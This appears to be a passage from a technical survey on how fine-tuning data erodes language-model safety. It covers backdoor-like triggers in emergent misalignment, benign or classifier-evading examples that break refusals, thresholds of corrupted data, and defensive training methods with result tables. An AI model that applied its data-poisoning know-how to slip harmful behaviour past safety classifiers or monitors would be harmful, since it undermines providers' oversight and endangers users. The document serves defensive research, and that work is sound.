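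Misalignment can stay hidden even when a dataset contains no good examples. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) trained three open models only on harmful medical advice. Every training prompt included an instruction to write the reply between two tags. The models gave misaligned answers 12% to 23% of the time when the test prompt included that instruction, and at most 1% of the time when it didn't. Adding good medical answers without the tags made little difference.

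The simple regression used earlier to explain backdoors does not predict such a sharp separation. With no clean data, it attributes half of the effect to the request itself, which predicts that much of the harm will remain without the trigger. The separation was also weaker for some topics. After training on risky financial advice, the Qwen model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time with the instruction and 16% without it.

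Rephrased versions of the medical instruction still made the Qwen model give misaligned answers 10% to 11% of the time, about half as often as the original wording did. Honest mistakes could create a similar trigger. If one contractor wrote most of the bad answers in a support dataset and always used the same template, the model might misbehave mainly when a user's request calls for that template.

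Dubiński and colleagues also tried training on clean data after the bad data, which worked much better than mixing the two. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful chat examples. Under the coding instruction, the resulting model gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, all to two of the eight questions. This was still above the original model's 0%, and about ten times the rate on the ordinary test.

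Another remedy adds an instruction to the bad examples that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, such as a request for wrong answers. This reduced misalignment on ordinary prompts, but the misalignment returned when a prompt repeated the instruction. In some experiments, harmless instructions with similar wording also brought it back.

A single breakdown point is useful only if the test detects the damage, and here a common test missed most of it at every share of bad data up to 90%. Prompts that resemble the bad examples would reveal more, but a company that knew which examples were bad could delete them. A company that doesn't know could instead write test prompts that cover every format and topic in its data.

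A single threshold also requires that harm never fall as the share of bad examples rises. Under the coding instruction, the average rate of misaligned answers rose with the share of insecure code, but the rate on some individual questions peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. One of these questions was an offer to grant the model a single wish. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each share (20%, 50% and 90%), and the confidence intervals at the peak and the low point did not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

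This may happen because models trained on more code answer more questions with code, which Wang and colleagues' judge, for example, does not classify as misaligned. Whatever the cause, a provider that sets separate limits for different kinds of harm could find that a model passes one limit when 90% of its fine-tuning data is corrupted but fails the same limit at 50%.

### How much depends on superficial features

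Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how robust emergent misalignment is. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first stage made the model misaligned, but only 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back.

The recovery was quick and lasting because the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, risky advice could make the model misaligned again. Answer length did not explain the original misalignment, which Rao and colleagues reproduced. They studied one model, mostly with one dataset, and did not vary the share of bad examples, so their results do not refute the thresholds found by other teams.

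They do give a reason for caution about quick cures. Wang and colleagues also reported that 35 training steps, with four correct examples each, almost eliminated misalignment in a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code. Correct health advice worked nearly as well as secure code. Before relying on such a cure, a provider should check that it still works when the corrective answers are not longer than the bad ones.

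Length also makes the corrupted share harder to interpret, because a long answer adds more terms to the training loss than a short one. Two experiments with the same share of bad examples can therefore expose a model to very different amounts of bad text. Suppose 25% of the examples are bad answers of 100 tokens and the rest are good answers of 300 tokens. The bad answers then supply only 10% of the tokens. If the lengths were reversed, they would supply 50%.

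The format of the examples also matters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared datasets with the same content written as advice or as code, and found that changing the format lowered misalignment by 52.5% on average. They also found that misalignment was strongest on the test prompts closest to the training data, as measured in the original model's internal activity. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73. Dubiński and colleagues similarly found that their models misbehaved mostly on prompts that resembled the bad examples.

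Li and colleagues reject the idea that the model adopts an evil persona. When they instructed a model to play an evil character, its behaviour did not depend on distance from any training data. They also found a pattern of internal activity associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. Removing that pattern from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned, so a single internal cause cannot explain the misalignment in both models.

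Other experiments support the persona explanation. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found features for deception, sarcasm and manipulation that became stronger in four open models after training on bad data. Strengthening individual features in aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and adjusting features in misaligned models restored nearly normal behaviour. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) found an internal direction that causes misalignment in Qwen2.5, the model family that Rao and colleagues tested.

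Both sides can produce misalignment by training on bad examples, so their dispute is about the mechanism. The evidence supports a real effect, but its size depends heavily on the form of the data and the choice of test. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* adds that measured rates are sensitive to the few questions most studies use, and that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways. A threshold measured on one dataset is therefore weak evidence about the threshold for another unless the length and format of the answers, the type of clean data and the test prompts are similar.

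## Safety lost through examples that contain nothing harmful

A model can stop refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning on data that contain no harmful examples. Its harm rate is then higher than the original model's even when the corrupted share is zero.

The simplified model of a short training run shows how this can happen. In that model, each harmful example added 0.1 to the log-odds of a harmful answer, and 47 of them raised the harm rate from 0.1% to 10%. Suppose an ordinary example has a hundredth of that effect. This is plausible because ordinary examples nearly always show the model answering a request, and the same weights produce both answers and refusals. After training on n examples, k of them harmful, the log-odds are

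z = z₀ + 0.001 · (n − k) + 0.1 · k.

With 1,000 examples, the model tolerates about 37 harmful ones instead of 47. With 5,000, the ordinary examples alone raise the harm rate to about 13%, so the breakdown point for τ = 10% is zero.

### Ordinary task data

Measured safety losses vary greatly between models and training methods. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports results, averaged over two seeds, for two aligned models after five passes through random examples from Alpaca. MMLU is a general-knowledge test with four options per question.

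| Model and training method | Harm rate before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples | MMLU before | MMLU after 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 69% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 69% | 65% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74% | 72% |

Training all the weights did the most damage to safety but also damaged the models' general abilities. After 5,000 examples, Llama's MMLU score was close to the 25% expected from guessing, and few customers would deploy such a model. The LoRA run on 5,000 examples is more worrying because the model kept most of its knowledge but answered 44.8% of harmful prompts. If the data were clean, the breakdown point of this setup is zero for any harm limit between 6.2% and 44.8%.

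Alpaca may contain some harmful examples. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a safety classifier over a cleaned version of the dataset, and it flagged 0.6% of the examples. At that rate, 5,000 examples would include about 30 flagged ones, and fine-tuning on far fewer openly harmful examples has broken a Llama model's safety. Flagged examples are a less likely explanation for the losses after fine-tuning on 100 examples, since a random 100 would include fewer than one on average.

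They also cannot explain losses from mathematics problems. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri found that LoRA training on GSM8K substantially weakened the safety of a Gemma model and a Llama model, though less than harmful data did. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared several datasets on two small models. A judge graded replies to 520 harmful prompts from 1 (harmless) to 5, and the table gives the average grades.

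| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3 1.7B, all weights | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA | Llama 3.2 3B, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SAMSum (summaries of chats) | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 random GSM8K problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

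Training on a hundred mathematics problems raised the Qwen model's harmfulness grade much of the way to its level after harmful training, but had no effect on the Llama model trained with LoRA. Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the Llama grades are slightly below the original model's.

Other results also show little or no loss of safety. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* reports that a Llama 2 model's average grade went from 1.18 to 1.13 after all its weights were trained on 100 random Alpaca examples. *When Safety Routing Breaks* used the same test prompts and similar training settings, yet its Llama 3.1 model gave harmful answers to three-quarters of them after training. The most obvious difference is the starting model, although the judges also differed. The effect of longer training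 is uncertain too. Fraser and colleagues cite one team that found slightly less harm after five passes than after one, and another that found harm generally rose with more passes.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that larger sets of ordinary data caused more damage. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was fine-tuned on between 3,000 and 50,000 Alpaca examples, and a separate model scored its replies, with higher scores meaning safer replies. The score was 3.8 after the smallest dataset and −0.3 after the largest. The safety lost when none of the data is harmful therefore depends on the size of the dataset as well as on the model and the training method.

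### Similarity between safety data and task data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested whether the original safety data affect how much safety survives fine-tuning. They started from Llama 2 models without safety training so that they could choose the safety examples. For each later task, they aligned models on the 5,000 safety examples most similar to the task data, the 5,000 least similar, or a random 5,000, and then fine-tuned them on the task. They measured similarity using the model's internal representations.

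| Model and task | Harm rate, most similar safety data | Random safety data | Least similar safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| 7B, SAMSum | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| 13B, Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| 13B, SAMSum | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |

The safety data least similar to the task gave the lowest harm rate in every row. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that safety training on a narrow range of examples close to the task is easier to overwrite.

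The effect is modest, however. The largest gap in the table is 10.3 points, and some of it probably existed before fine-tuning, when the 13B models had average harm rates of 16.7% with similar safety data and 10.3% with dissimilar data. Most of the percentages are consistent with a test of 300 prompts, which would give each rate a standard error of two to three points, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance. Fine-tuning raised the harm rate by about 30 to 65 points, regardless of the safety data used.

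### How harmless training could reach safety

Springer and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for these losses. They start from the argument that harmless fine-tuning should be safe. Suppose safety depends on 1,000 directions in the space of a model's 8 billion weights. A random update would put only about one eight-millionth of its squared length into those directions, so it would almost always leave safety intact.

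They measure the loss of alignment, Δu, as the drop in the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal safe replies. They assume that the aligned model, with weights θ₀, already matches those replies exactly. It is then at a maximum, and a small change Δθ in the weights costs about

Δu ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ.

F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sharply the reply probabilities change in each direction. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, then for a step of 0.1, half the curvature times the step squared is 0.5 in the first direction and 0.00005 in the second.

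Their theory applies when three conditions hold:

1. A few directions have curvature of at least λ, and the remaining directions have almost none.
2. The first gradient of the fine-tuning loss, g, has almost no component in those sensitive directions.
3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns later updates towards them. Formally, ‖F^(1/2) P H g‖ ≥ γ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, P keeps only the sensitive directions, and γ is a positive number.

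If training follows the gradient smoothly for a time t (roughly the learning rate times the number of steps), the weights move by

θ(t) − θ₀ = −t·g + (t²/2)·Hg + terms of order t³.

Under the second condition, the first term has almost no component in the sensitive directions. The next term does, so movement in those directions grows with t², where t is training time. The loss of alignment grows with the square of that movement, so it is about γ²t⁴/8. Training for twice as long would then multiply the loss of alignment by 16.

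A model with two weights, x and y, illustrates this. Let x affect only the customer's task, and let y be the sensitive weight, with a safety loss of ½λy². Let the fine-tuning loss be −x − cxy. At the start, x = y = 0 and the gradient is entirely along x, so training changes only x. Once x is positive, raising y also lowers the fine-tuning loss. After time t, x is about t, y is about ct²/2, and the safety loss is about λc²t⁴/8.

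A method that checks only the first update would find nothing wrong in this example. Springer and colleagues conclude that a provider must keep updating any such check as the weights change.

### How well the proof and experiments support it

The proof of the fourth-power law has a gap. Its lower bound on the loss subtracts an error of order t³, which can be larger than the t⁴ term when t is small. The bound can then be negative, in which case it guarantees nothing about the loss.

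The three conditions alone are not enough. If the safety loss in the two-weight example is changed to ½λ(y − cx²/2)², it has the same value, slope and curvature at the starting point as before, so all three conditions still hold. But the safe region now bends with the training path, and the loss grows only as t⁸. An appendix by Springer and colleagues adds a condition that would exclude this case, by requiring γ to exceed a term for how fast the sensitive directions rotate, but it keeps the subtracted t³ error.

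The second condition also allows a small first-order movement into the sensitive directions. Very early in training, this movement can be larger than the t² term, so the fourth-power law could at best describe a middle period. The theory also assumes plain gradient descent rather than Adam.

The experiments partly support the first condition. Springer and colleagues estimated F from 100 safe replies and found that a few directions dominated. Some concentration was inevitable, because a matrix built from 100 gradients can have curvature in at most 100 directions. *When Safety Routing Breaks* provides a better comparison because it also measured curvature on 100 science questions. The sharpest direction accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for safety and 27% for science.

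However, a model may lose safety quickly even without sharp curvature at the start. In the same work, extra safety training lowered the measured curvature about a hundredfold in most layers, but fine-tuning all the weights on 100 Alpaca examples still raised the Llama model's harm rate from 0% to 59.6%. The low curvature partly reflects the model's confidence, because a model that already refuses with near certainty has almost no gradient on refusals.

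Springer and colleagues also measured how much of the total weight change lay in the sensitive directions after fine-tuning. When they trained all the weights, this overlap was larger for harmful data and bad advice than for ordinary data. The exception was a selected set of 100 harmless Alpaca examples, which raised the average grade to about 3.7 in both models although its overlap was not clearly larger. The measure therefore failed in the case that is most important for the theory to explain. With LoRA, overlap had no clear relation to harm.

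No experiment in the paper tests the fourth-power law itself, which would require measuring the loss at successive points in training. The researchers also did not measure γ, because the second derivatives required too much computation.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues followed models during training, comparing the weights at each step with the direction in which openly harmful fine-tuning moves them. Training on 5,000 harmless examples moved a Qwen model in that direction quickly at first and more slowly later, while the geometric account predicts slow movement that accelerates. The two can still be compatible, since the harmful direction need not be one of the sharply curved ones. But most of the safety loss came late, with the safety score falling only from about 5 to 4 during the fast movement and then dropping below 1.

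*When Safety Routing Breaks* supports a different explanation, in which the model still detects harmful requests but this detection no longer triggers a refusal. Replacing the damaged Llama model's last-layer activity with the aligned model's restored 97% of the lost preference for refusing. Starting each reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the harm rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. This explanation would account for safety disappearing after so little training, without relying on the fourth-power law.

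### Unusual examples as 1% of a dataset

Some harmless examples do much more damage than others. *Benign Samples Matter!* reports an average grade of 3.71 for Llama 2 after training on 100 unusual examples from Dolly, a public set of instructions written by people. The grade was 1.21 after training on 100 random Dolly examples and 3.55 after training on 100 openly harmful examples. Three safety classifiers flagged none of the unusual examples but at least 91 of the harmful ones. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that process sound, where training on selected harmless recordings raised the attack success rate from single digits to as much as 87%.

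A customer would rarely train on such examples alone, so the researchers mixed 20 of them with 1,980 random examples from Dolly, making them 1% of the dataset. After one pass through the data, the model was considerably more harmful than one trained only on random examples. The damage was greater with smaller batches, which give the model more updates.

Later training on clean data did not fully undo the damage. In another experiment, the model first learned from 100 unusual examples and then from 2,000 medical questions and answers. Its average grade was between 2.78 and 3.39, depending on the learning rate, compared with 1.31 for a model trained only on the medical data.

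### The dose experiment in *Safety Offset Learning*

Wang, Hu and colleagues varied the share of another kind of harmless example that damages safety. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on datasets of 1,000 examples, filling the rest of each with ordinary Alpaca data. Their harm rate is the fraction of harmful prompts whose replies contained no refusal phrase. A judge also graded the replies from 1 to 5.

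| Share of damaging examples | Harm rate | Average grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 1.04 |
| 10% | 11% | 1.33 |
| 30% | 15% | 1.42 |
| 50% | 15% | 1.40 |
| 70% | 30% | 1.48 |
| 90% | 72% | 2.27 |
| 100% | 94% | 2.47 |

Most of the increase in the harm rate came after these examples exceeded 70% of the data, so they are far weaker than openly harmful ones, which broke a larger Llama model when they made up 5% of a 100-example dataset. The threshold still depends on the harm limit τ. It lies below 10% for τ = 10%, between 50% and 70% for τ = 20%, and between 70% and 90% for τ = 50%. The 94% harm rate also overstates the danger, because the judge graded many replies without a refusal phrase as not very harmful.

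The number of damaging examples seems to matter here as well as their share. When the researchers kept all 1,000 damaging examples and added 2,000 ordinary ones, the damaging share fell to 33%, but the harm rate was still 96% with SAMSum and 56% with GSM8K. In the table, 300 damaging examples at a similar share gave a harm rate of only 15%. The comparison is rough because the ordinary data differed.

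Wang, Hu and colleagues think that the examples teach the model to answer requests it would previously have refused, and that this carries over to harmful requests. A safety classifier flagged none of the examples in the damaging dataset, though the researchers had already removed any that a different classifier flagged. The same safety classifier flagged some examples in ordinary Alpaca.

### When reviewers cannot agree on the corrupted share

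A company might have good reasons to train on such examples. Suppose a pharmacy's model refuses harmless questions about cough medicine, so the pharmacy fine-tunes it on correct answers to them. The pharmacy wants every example in the data, and a reviewer would approve them all. If the training also weakens refusals of dangerous requests, the corrupted share could be counted as 0%, because the content is harmless, or as 100%, because all the examples contributed to the harm. The result of the dose experiment at full strength could likewise be plotted at either end of a graph of harm against ε.

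The earlier definition of a breakdown point starts from a clean dataset and counts the examples that corruption changes. If reviewers cannot tell which examples are corrupted, they cannot agree on that count or check a claim that a model tolerates 2% corruption. This problem is more basic than a classifier missing some bad examples, because even a perfect reading of the text would not identify the corrupted ones.

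One reply is to define corruption by effect. An example z in a dataset D would count as corrupted if training with it gives a noticeably higher harm rate than training without it:

H(A(θ₀, D)) − H(A(θ₀, D without z)) > δ.

Judging examples by their effect on the model identifies risks that content classifiers miss. Wang, Zhang and colleagues estimated each example's effect by comparing the update it causes with the updates from harmful training and safety training. They ranked the examples in Dolly by this score and trained a Qwen model separately on 1,000 examples from each of five bands. The harm rates, from the highest band to the lowest, were 71%, 29%, 10%, 7% and 3%. The harm rate fell from each band to the next in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and harmful reference data they tried.

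Applying the definition exactly to 5,000 examples takes 5,001 training runs, even without any noise. If the results of repeated runs have a standard deviation of two percentage points, measuring one example's effect to within a standard error of 0.1 points takes about 800 runs with the example and 800 without it.

An example's effect also depends on the other examples in the dataset. If 28 examples of a certain kind are enough to break a model and the dataset contains 40, removing any one leaves the model broken. None of the 40 would count as corrupted if judged by its individual effect, although removing all of them would keep the model safe.

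An estimated score avoids the repeated training, but its values depend on the researchers' choices. The top band's harm rate was originally 71%, but it was 45% with a different set of harmful reference data and 38% when the researchers computed the scores from a less suitable starting point. Other scoring methods ranked the same data differently, and for one of them the middle band did the most damage. The scores also have no natural cutoff, so the corrupted share of the same file could be 20%, 40% or 60%, depending on the cutoff the provider chooses.

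An example that is safe for fine-tuning one model may not be safe for another. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues ranked Dolly using the Qwen model and then trained a Llama model on the lowest band, the harm rate was 28%. The rate was 5% when they used a ranking made for the Llama model itself. A customer would therefore need a new value of ε for each model it fine-tuned.

Removing the worst examples may not leave a safe remainder, either. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports that training all of the Llama model's weights on the 100 Alpaca examples that one method ranked least risky still gave a harm rate of 53%, compared with 76% for random examples. With another ranking method and a version of the model given extra safety training, the examples ranked least risky did more damage than random ones, with harm rates of 71% and 63%.

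The first premise behind a breakdown point is that clean data alone do no harm. Defining corruption by its effect also makes this premise true by definition for individual examples. A tolerance defined this way predicts little unless someone can measure the effects before training.

It is more practical to define corrupted examples by their content and separately measure the harm rate after fine-tuning with none of them. If the limit on the harm rate, τ, is 10%, the Llama model trained with LoRA on 100 Alpaca examples had a harm rate of 2.4%, which leaves 7.6 points for any harmful examples to add. The same model trained on 5,000 Alpaca examples already exceeded the limit by almost 35 points.

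## Training methods that limit the effect of corrupted examples

A provider that cannot find every corrupted example can still change the training method to limit the damage. Researchers have tried to keep the model close to its original safe behaviour during ordinary fine-tuning. In preference training, where corruption can be as simple as a swapped label, they have changed the loss so that very implausible labels lose their influence.

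### Holding a model near its safe behaviour

Some methods prepare the model before it is fine-tuned on the customer's data. Vaccine perturbs the model's internal representations during safety training, so that shifts during fine-tuning do less harm. Booster simulates a step of harmful training and penalises the model if that step would sharply lower its loss on harmful examples.

Other methods act during fine-tuning. Lisa alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety data, while pulling the weights back towards the aligned model's. SafeGrad computes one gradient for the customer's task and another that keeps replies close to the aligned model's, then removes the conflict between them. AsFT penalises weight changes that depart from the direction in which safety training moved the model. SafeLoRA is instead applied after fine-tuning, and projects the weight changes in selected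 layers onto directions associated with safety.

Antibody, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, combines preparation with a change to the update rule. For each training example, it compares the probability of the given reply y with that of a standard refusal y_r:

r = log [ π(y|x) / π(y_r|x) ].

Each example's gradient then has a weight proportional to exp(r/T), where T is a fixed temperature, and the weights in a batch sum to 1. If T = 1 and a batch has nine ordinary examples with r = 2 and one harmful example with r = −3, the harmful example has a weight of 0.07%, compared with 10% in ordinary training.

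The weights work only while the model is still more likely to refuse than to comply. The preparation stage therefore also trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated training step on harmful data. Nguyen and colleagues measured what each part contributed when 20% of 1,000 GSM8K examples were harmful. Ordinary training of a Llama 2 model gave a harm rate of 23.9%. A preparation step similar to Booster's lowered it to 13.0%, the weights lowered it to 4.4%, and the extra refusal training lowered it to 1.2%.

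### A limit on how many safety examples get worse

Many of these methods control the average loss on safety data, which can hide serious failures. If 95 of 100 safe replies keep their probability and the other five lose 2 units of log-probability each, the average loss rises by only 0.1. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab) instead limits the fraction of safety examples on which the model may get noticeably worse.

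For each of N trusted safety examples, let Δ_i be the fall in the log-probability of the safe reply since the start of fine-tuning. A fall of 0.1 makes the reply about 10% less likely. The limit is

(1/N) · (number of examples with Δ_i > m) ≤ v,

where m is the largest acceptable fall and v the tolerated fraction. A count changes in jumps, so it gives training no useful gradient. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a ramp of slope s:

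G = (1/N) Σ max(1 + s(Δ_i − m), 0) − v ≤ 0.

The ramp is never negative and is above 1 whenever Δ_i exceeds m, so its average is at least the fraction it replaces. Keeping G at or below zero therefore enforces the original limit.

They chose m = 0.1, v = 0.05 and s = 10. With these values, 1 + s(Δ_i − m) simplifies to 10Δ_i, and the condition becomes

average of max(Δ_i, 0) ≤ 0.005.

As tested, the method limits the average drop in the likelihood of safe replies, although gains on some replies cannot offset losses on others. The limit is strict, since the model would reach it if 5% of the safe replies became 10% less likely and the rest did not change.

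Ordinary training moves the weights in the direction −∇L, where L is the loss on the customer's data. The new method picks the closest direction d that satisfies ∇G·d ≤ −κG. The solution has a closed form:

d = −∇L − λ∇G, with λ = max(0, (κG − ∇G·∇L) / ‖∇G‖²).

When the ordinary step already satisfies the condition, λ is zero and the step is unchanged. Otherwise, the correction removes just enough of the step to satisfy the condition. For a model with two weights, suppose the ordinary step is (1, 1), ∇G is (0, 2), and G is zero. Then λ = 0.5 and the corrected step is (1, 0), which removes only the part that would raise G.

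When κ is the inverse of the learning rate, the condition means, to a first approximation, that one step may take the model up to the limit but not past it, and that a model already over the limit must return to it in one step. The guarantee requires exact values of G and its gradient, but the experiments estimated both from ten safety examples per step. The experiments also used a version of Adam, which rescales the corrected step and can change its direction.

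### Harm rates at different corrupted shares

Entesari and Fazlyab compared the methods on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it with LoRA for 20 passes over 1,000 examples, a mixture of SST2 film-review sentences and harmful examples. A classifier scored replies to 700 harmful prompts. The aligned model's harm rate was 35.0%. The table gives averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of up to five points.

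| Method | 5% harmful | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 42.5% | 43.7% | 51.6% | 54.6% |
| Vaccine | 57.5% | 60.4% | 66.5% | 68.8% |
| Booster | 46.4% | 49.3% | 60.0% | 66.5% |
| Lisa | 39.5% | 42.1% | 44.7% | 48.9% |
| SafeGrad | 37.7% | 39.3% | 41.5% | 44.5% |
| AsFT | 37.8% | 37.4% | 36.0% | 37.1% |
| SafeLoRA | 35.1% | 36.1% | 36.4% | 36.3% |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | 31.1% | 32.5% | 33.9% | 34.0% |

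Without a safeguard, the harm rate rose gradually, by 12 points as the corrupted share grew tenfold, so the tolerable share depends on the harm limit, τ. For τ = 50%, the unprotected model crosses the limit between 10% and 25% harmful data. For τ = 40%, it has already crossed at 5%, while Lisa crosses between 5% and 10% and SafeGrad between 10% and 25%. The last three methods stay below 40% throughout. No run used clean data alone, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the first 50 harmful examples from that of the film reviews.

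Harm rates varied somewhat by task. Without a safeguard, they were 4.5 to 9.1 points higher with GSM8K problems than with film reviews, while the rates with news articles were within a point of those with film reviews.

Vaccine and Booster did worse than no safeguard at every share of corrupted examples. However, Nguyen and colleagues found that Booster did better than no safeguard when they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 1,000 GSM8K and harmful examples, also for 20 passes.

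| Harmful share | No safeguard | Vaccine | Booster | Lisa | Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.1% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 10.7% | 7.2% | 1.8% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 15.6% | 13.1% | 2.9% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| 15% | 19.1% | 19.6% | 5.1% | 4.6% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 23.9% | 23.6% | 9.1% | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 25% | 27.9% | 29.3% | 13.5% | 8.2% | 1.3% |

The length of safety training may explain part of the disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues made 20 passes through the safety data for every method, whereas Entesari and Fazlyab made 20 for Vaccine and Booster but three for the others. The two studies also used different starting models and safety data. Nguyen and colleagues trained on refusals, while Entesari and Fazlyab used replies labeled safe in BeaverTails, a public dataset.

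Booster's protection weakens as the share grows. For τ = 5%, it moves the crossing point from below 5% harmful data to just under 15%, and its harm rate then climbs almost as steeply as the unprotected model's. Antibody's curve is nearly flat, but when Entesari and Fazlyab tested it on their Qwen model at a share of 50%, the harm rate rose from 20.4% to 51.9% with GSM8K problems, though only to 27.3% with film reviews.

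Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, tested several of these methods while training all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Their own method, also called Surgery, works on attention heads, the parts of the model that determine how much each token draws on the others. Heads often direct much of their attention to a single token, called the sink. Surgery penalises any head that attends more to the sink when the reply is harmful than when it is a refusal. As the harmful share of the training data increased from 0% to 20%, the harm rate rose from 15.1% to 28.0% with no safeguard, from 11.3% to 14.8% with Lisa, from 15.0% to 17.2% with AsFT and from 5.5% to 9.3% with Surgery.

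The same team held the share of harmful examples at 10% and increased the dataset from 500 to 2,500 examples. Without a safeguard, the harm rate stayed between 24% and 28%. Ham and colleagues, however, found that harm almost quadrupled as the dataset grew, and Nguyen and colleagues also found more harm in larger datasets at a fixed share of 20%. These results may not conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, whose harm rate had nearly levelled off by 100 harmful examples even when the dataset's size did not change. Adding more harmful examples after that point would have little effect, so their experiment cannot show whether the count or the share matters.

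### What the protection costs

On film reviews, all of these methods kept the Qwen model's accuracy above 94% even when 50% of the examples were harmful. Mathematics problems are harder to learn, and the methods that kept harm low there also prevented much of the learning. The table gives Entesari and Fazlyab's results for GSM8K. The aligned model started with a harm rate of 35.0% and an accuracy of 17.0%.

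| Method | Harm rate, 5% harmful | Accuracy, 5% harmful | Harm rate, 50% harmful | Accuracy, 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 47.0% | 66.5% | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| SafeGrad | 41.5% | 62.3% | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| Lisa | 42.0% | 37.7% | 53.2% | 29.0% |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | 38.6% | 39.5% | 36.0% | 26.7% |
| AsFT | 36.7% | 15.3% | 34.8% | 13.8% |
| SafeLoRA | 35.4% | 14.7% | 35.8% | 13.5% |

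AsFT and SafeLoRA left the model no better at mathematics than before, so their flat harm curves on this task mean little. Entesari and Fazlyab argue that the fair comparison is among methods that keep harm near the aligned model's level, and among those, the model trained with their method learned the most. A customer might still prefer SafeGrad, because at a 5% share it gave 23 points more accuracy than their method, but also about three points more harm. If the lowest acceptable accuracy u were 60%, SafeGrad would be the only safeguard in the table to meet it, and only at the lower share.

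The starting models were also far from safe. Entesari and Fazlyab first trained each model on 5,000 replies labelled safe. By their own measure, this lowered the harm rate of the smaller Qwen model from 43.0% to 35.0%, but raised that of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model from 43.4% to 54.6% and that of a Llama 3.1 model from 55.3% to 78.6%. When half of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, their method kept the Llama model's harm rate between 77.6% and 79.4%, compared with 89% to 92% without a safeguard. The method limits how much worse a model gets, so a provider that needs a low harm rate has to start with a model that already has one.

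Computing the extra gradient doubled the time per training step. SafeGrad took 2.4 times as long as ordinary training, AsFT took 3.7 times as long, and Lisa took about the same time as ordinary training. Entesari and Fazlyab also tried a version that needs less computation because it includes the safety gradient in the main calculation, but it provides less step-by-step protection. With GSM8K problems, its harm rate was 38.0%, compared with 30.3% for the full method in the same comparison.

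The method also depends on trusted safety data. Surgery and Antibody also require known harmful examples, which a provider can take from public collections.

### Whether the breakdown point rises

A method that weakens each harmful example delays the damage but does not cap it. In the simplified model of a short training run, 47 harmful examples raised the harm rate from 0.1% to 10%. If a safeguard cut each example's effect to a tenth, reaching 10% would take 470 examples. Training for ten passes through the data instead of one would bring the number back to 47.

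Experiments with longer or faster training are consistent with this. Nguyen and colleagues found that Booster's harm rate rose substantially between 10 and 100 passes. Antibody's stayed below 10%, but it also began to climb steeply at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times the usual setting. Liu and colleagues also raised the learning rate tenfold, and harm increased under every method they tried. Most of those models lost nearly all their mathematical ability, so no customer would deploy them. AsFT was the exception. Its accuracy was 71.7%, and its harm rate rose only from 16.1% to 19.3%.

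The limit on safety examples, by contrast, would keep G from rising above zero even if every example the customer uploaded were harmful, provided the gradients were exact and the steps very small. The breakdown point for G would then be 1. But a provider needs to limit the harm rate, and G measures the probability of stored safe replies.

These two quantities can diverge. Entesari and Fazlyab applied their method to the safer Qwen model produced by Antibody's preparation, and measured Δ_i from that model. After fine-tuning on film reviews with a 50% harmful share, the model's harm rate rose from 20.4% to 37.8%. They suggest that the probability of the stored replies does not capture all the safety the preparation had added, and that their settings, chosen for another model, were too loose. The flat curve in their sweep is therefore good evidence about one kind of corruption on one starting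 model, but it does not establish a higher breakdown point for the harm rate.

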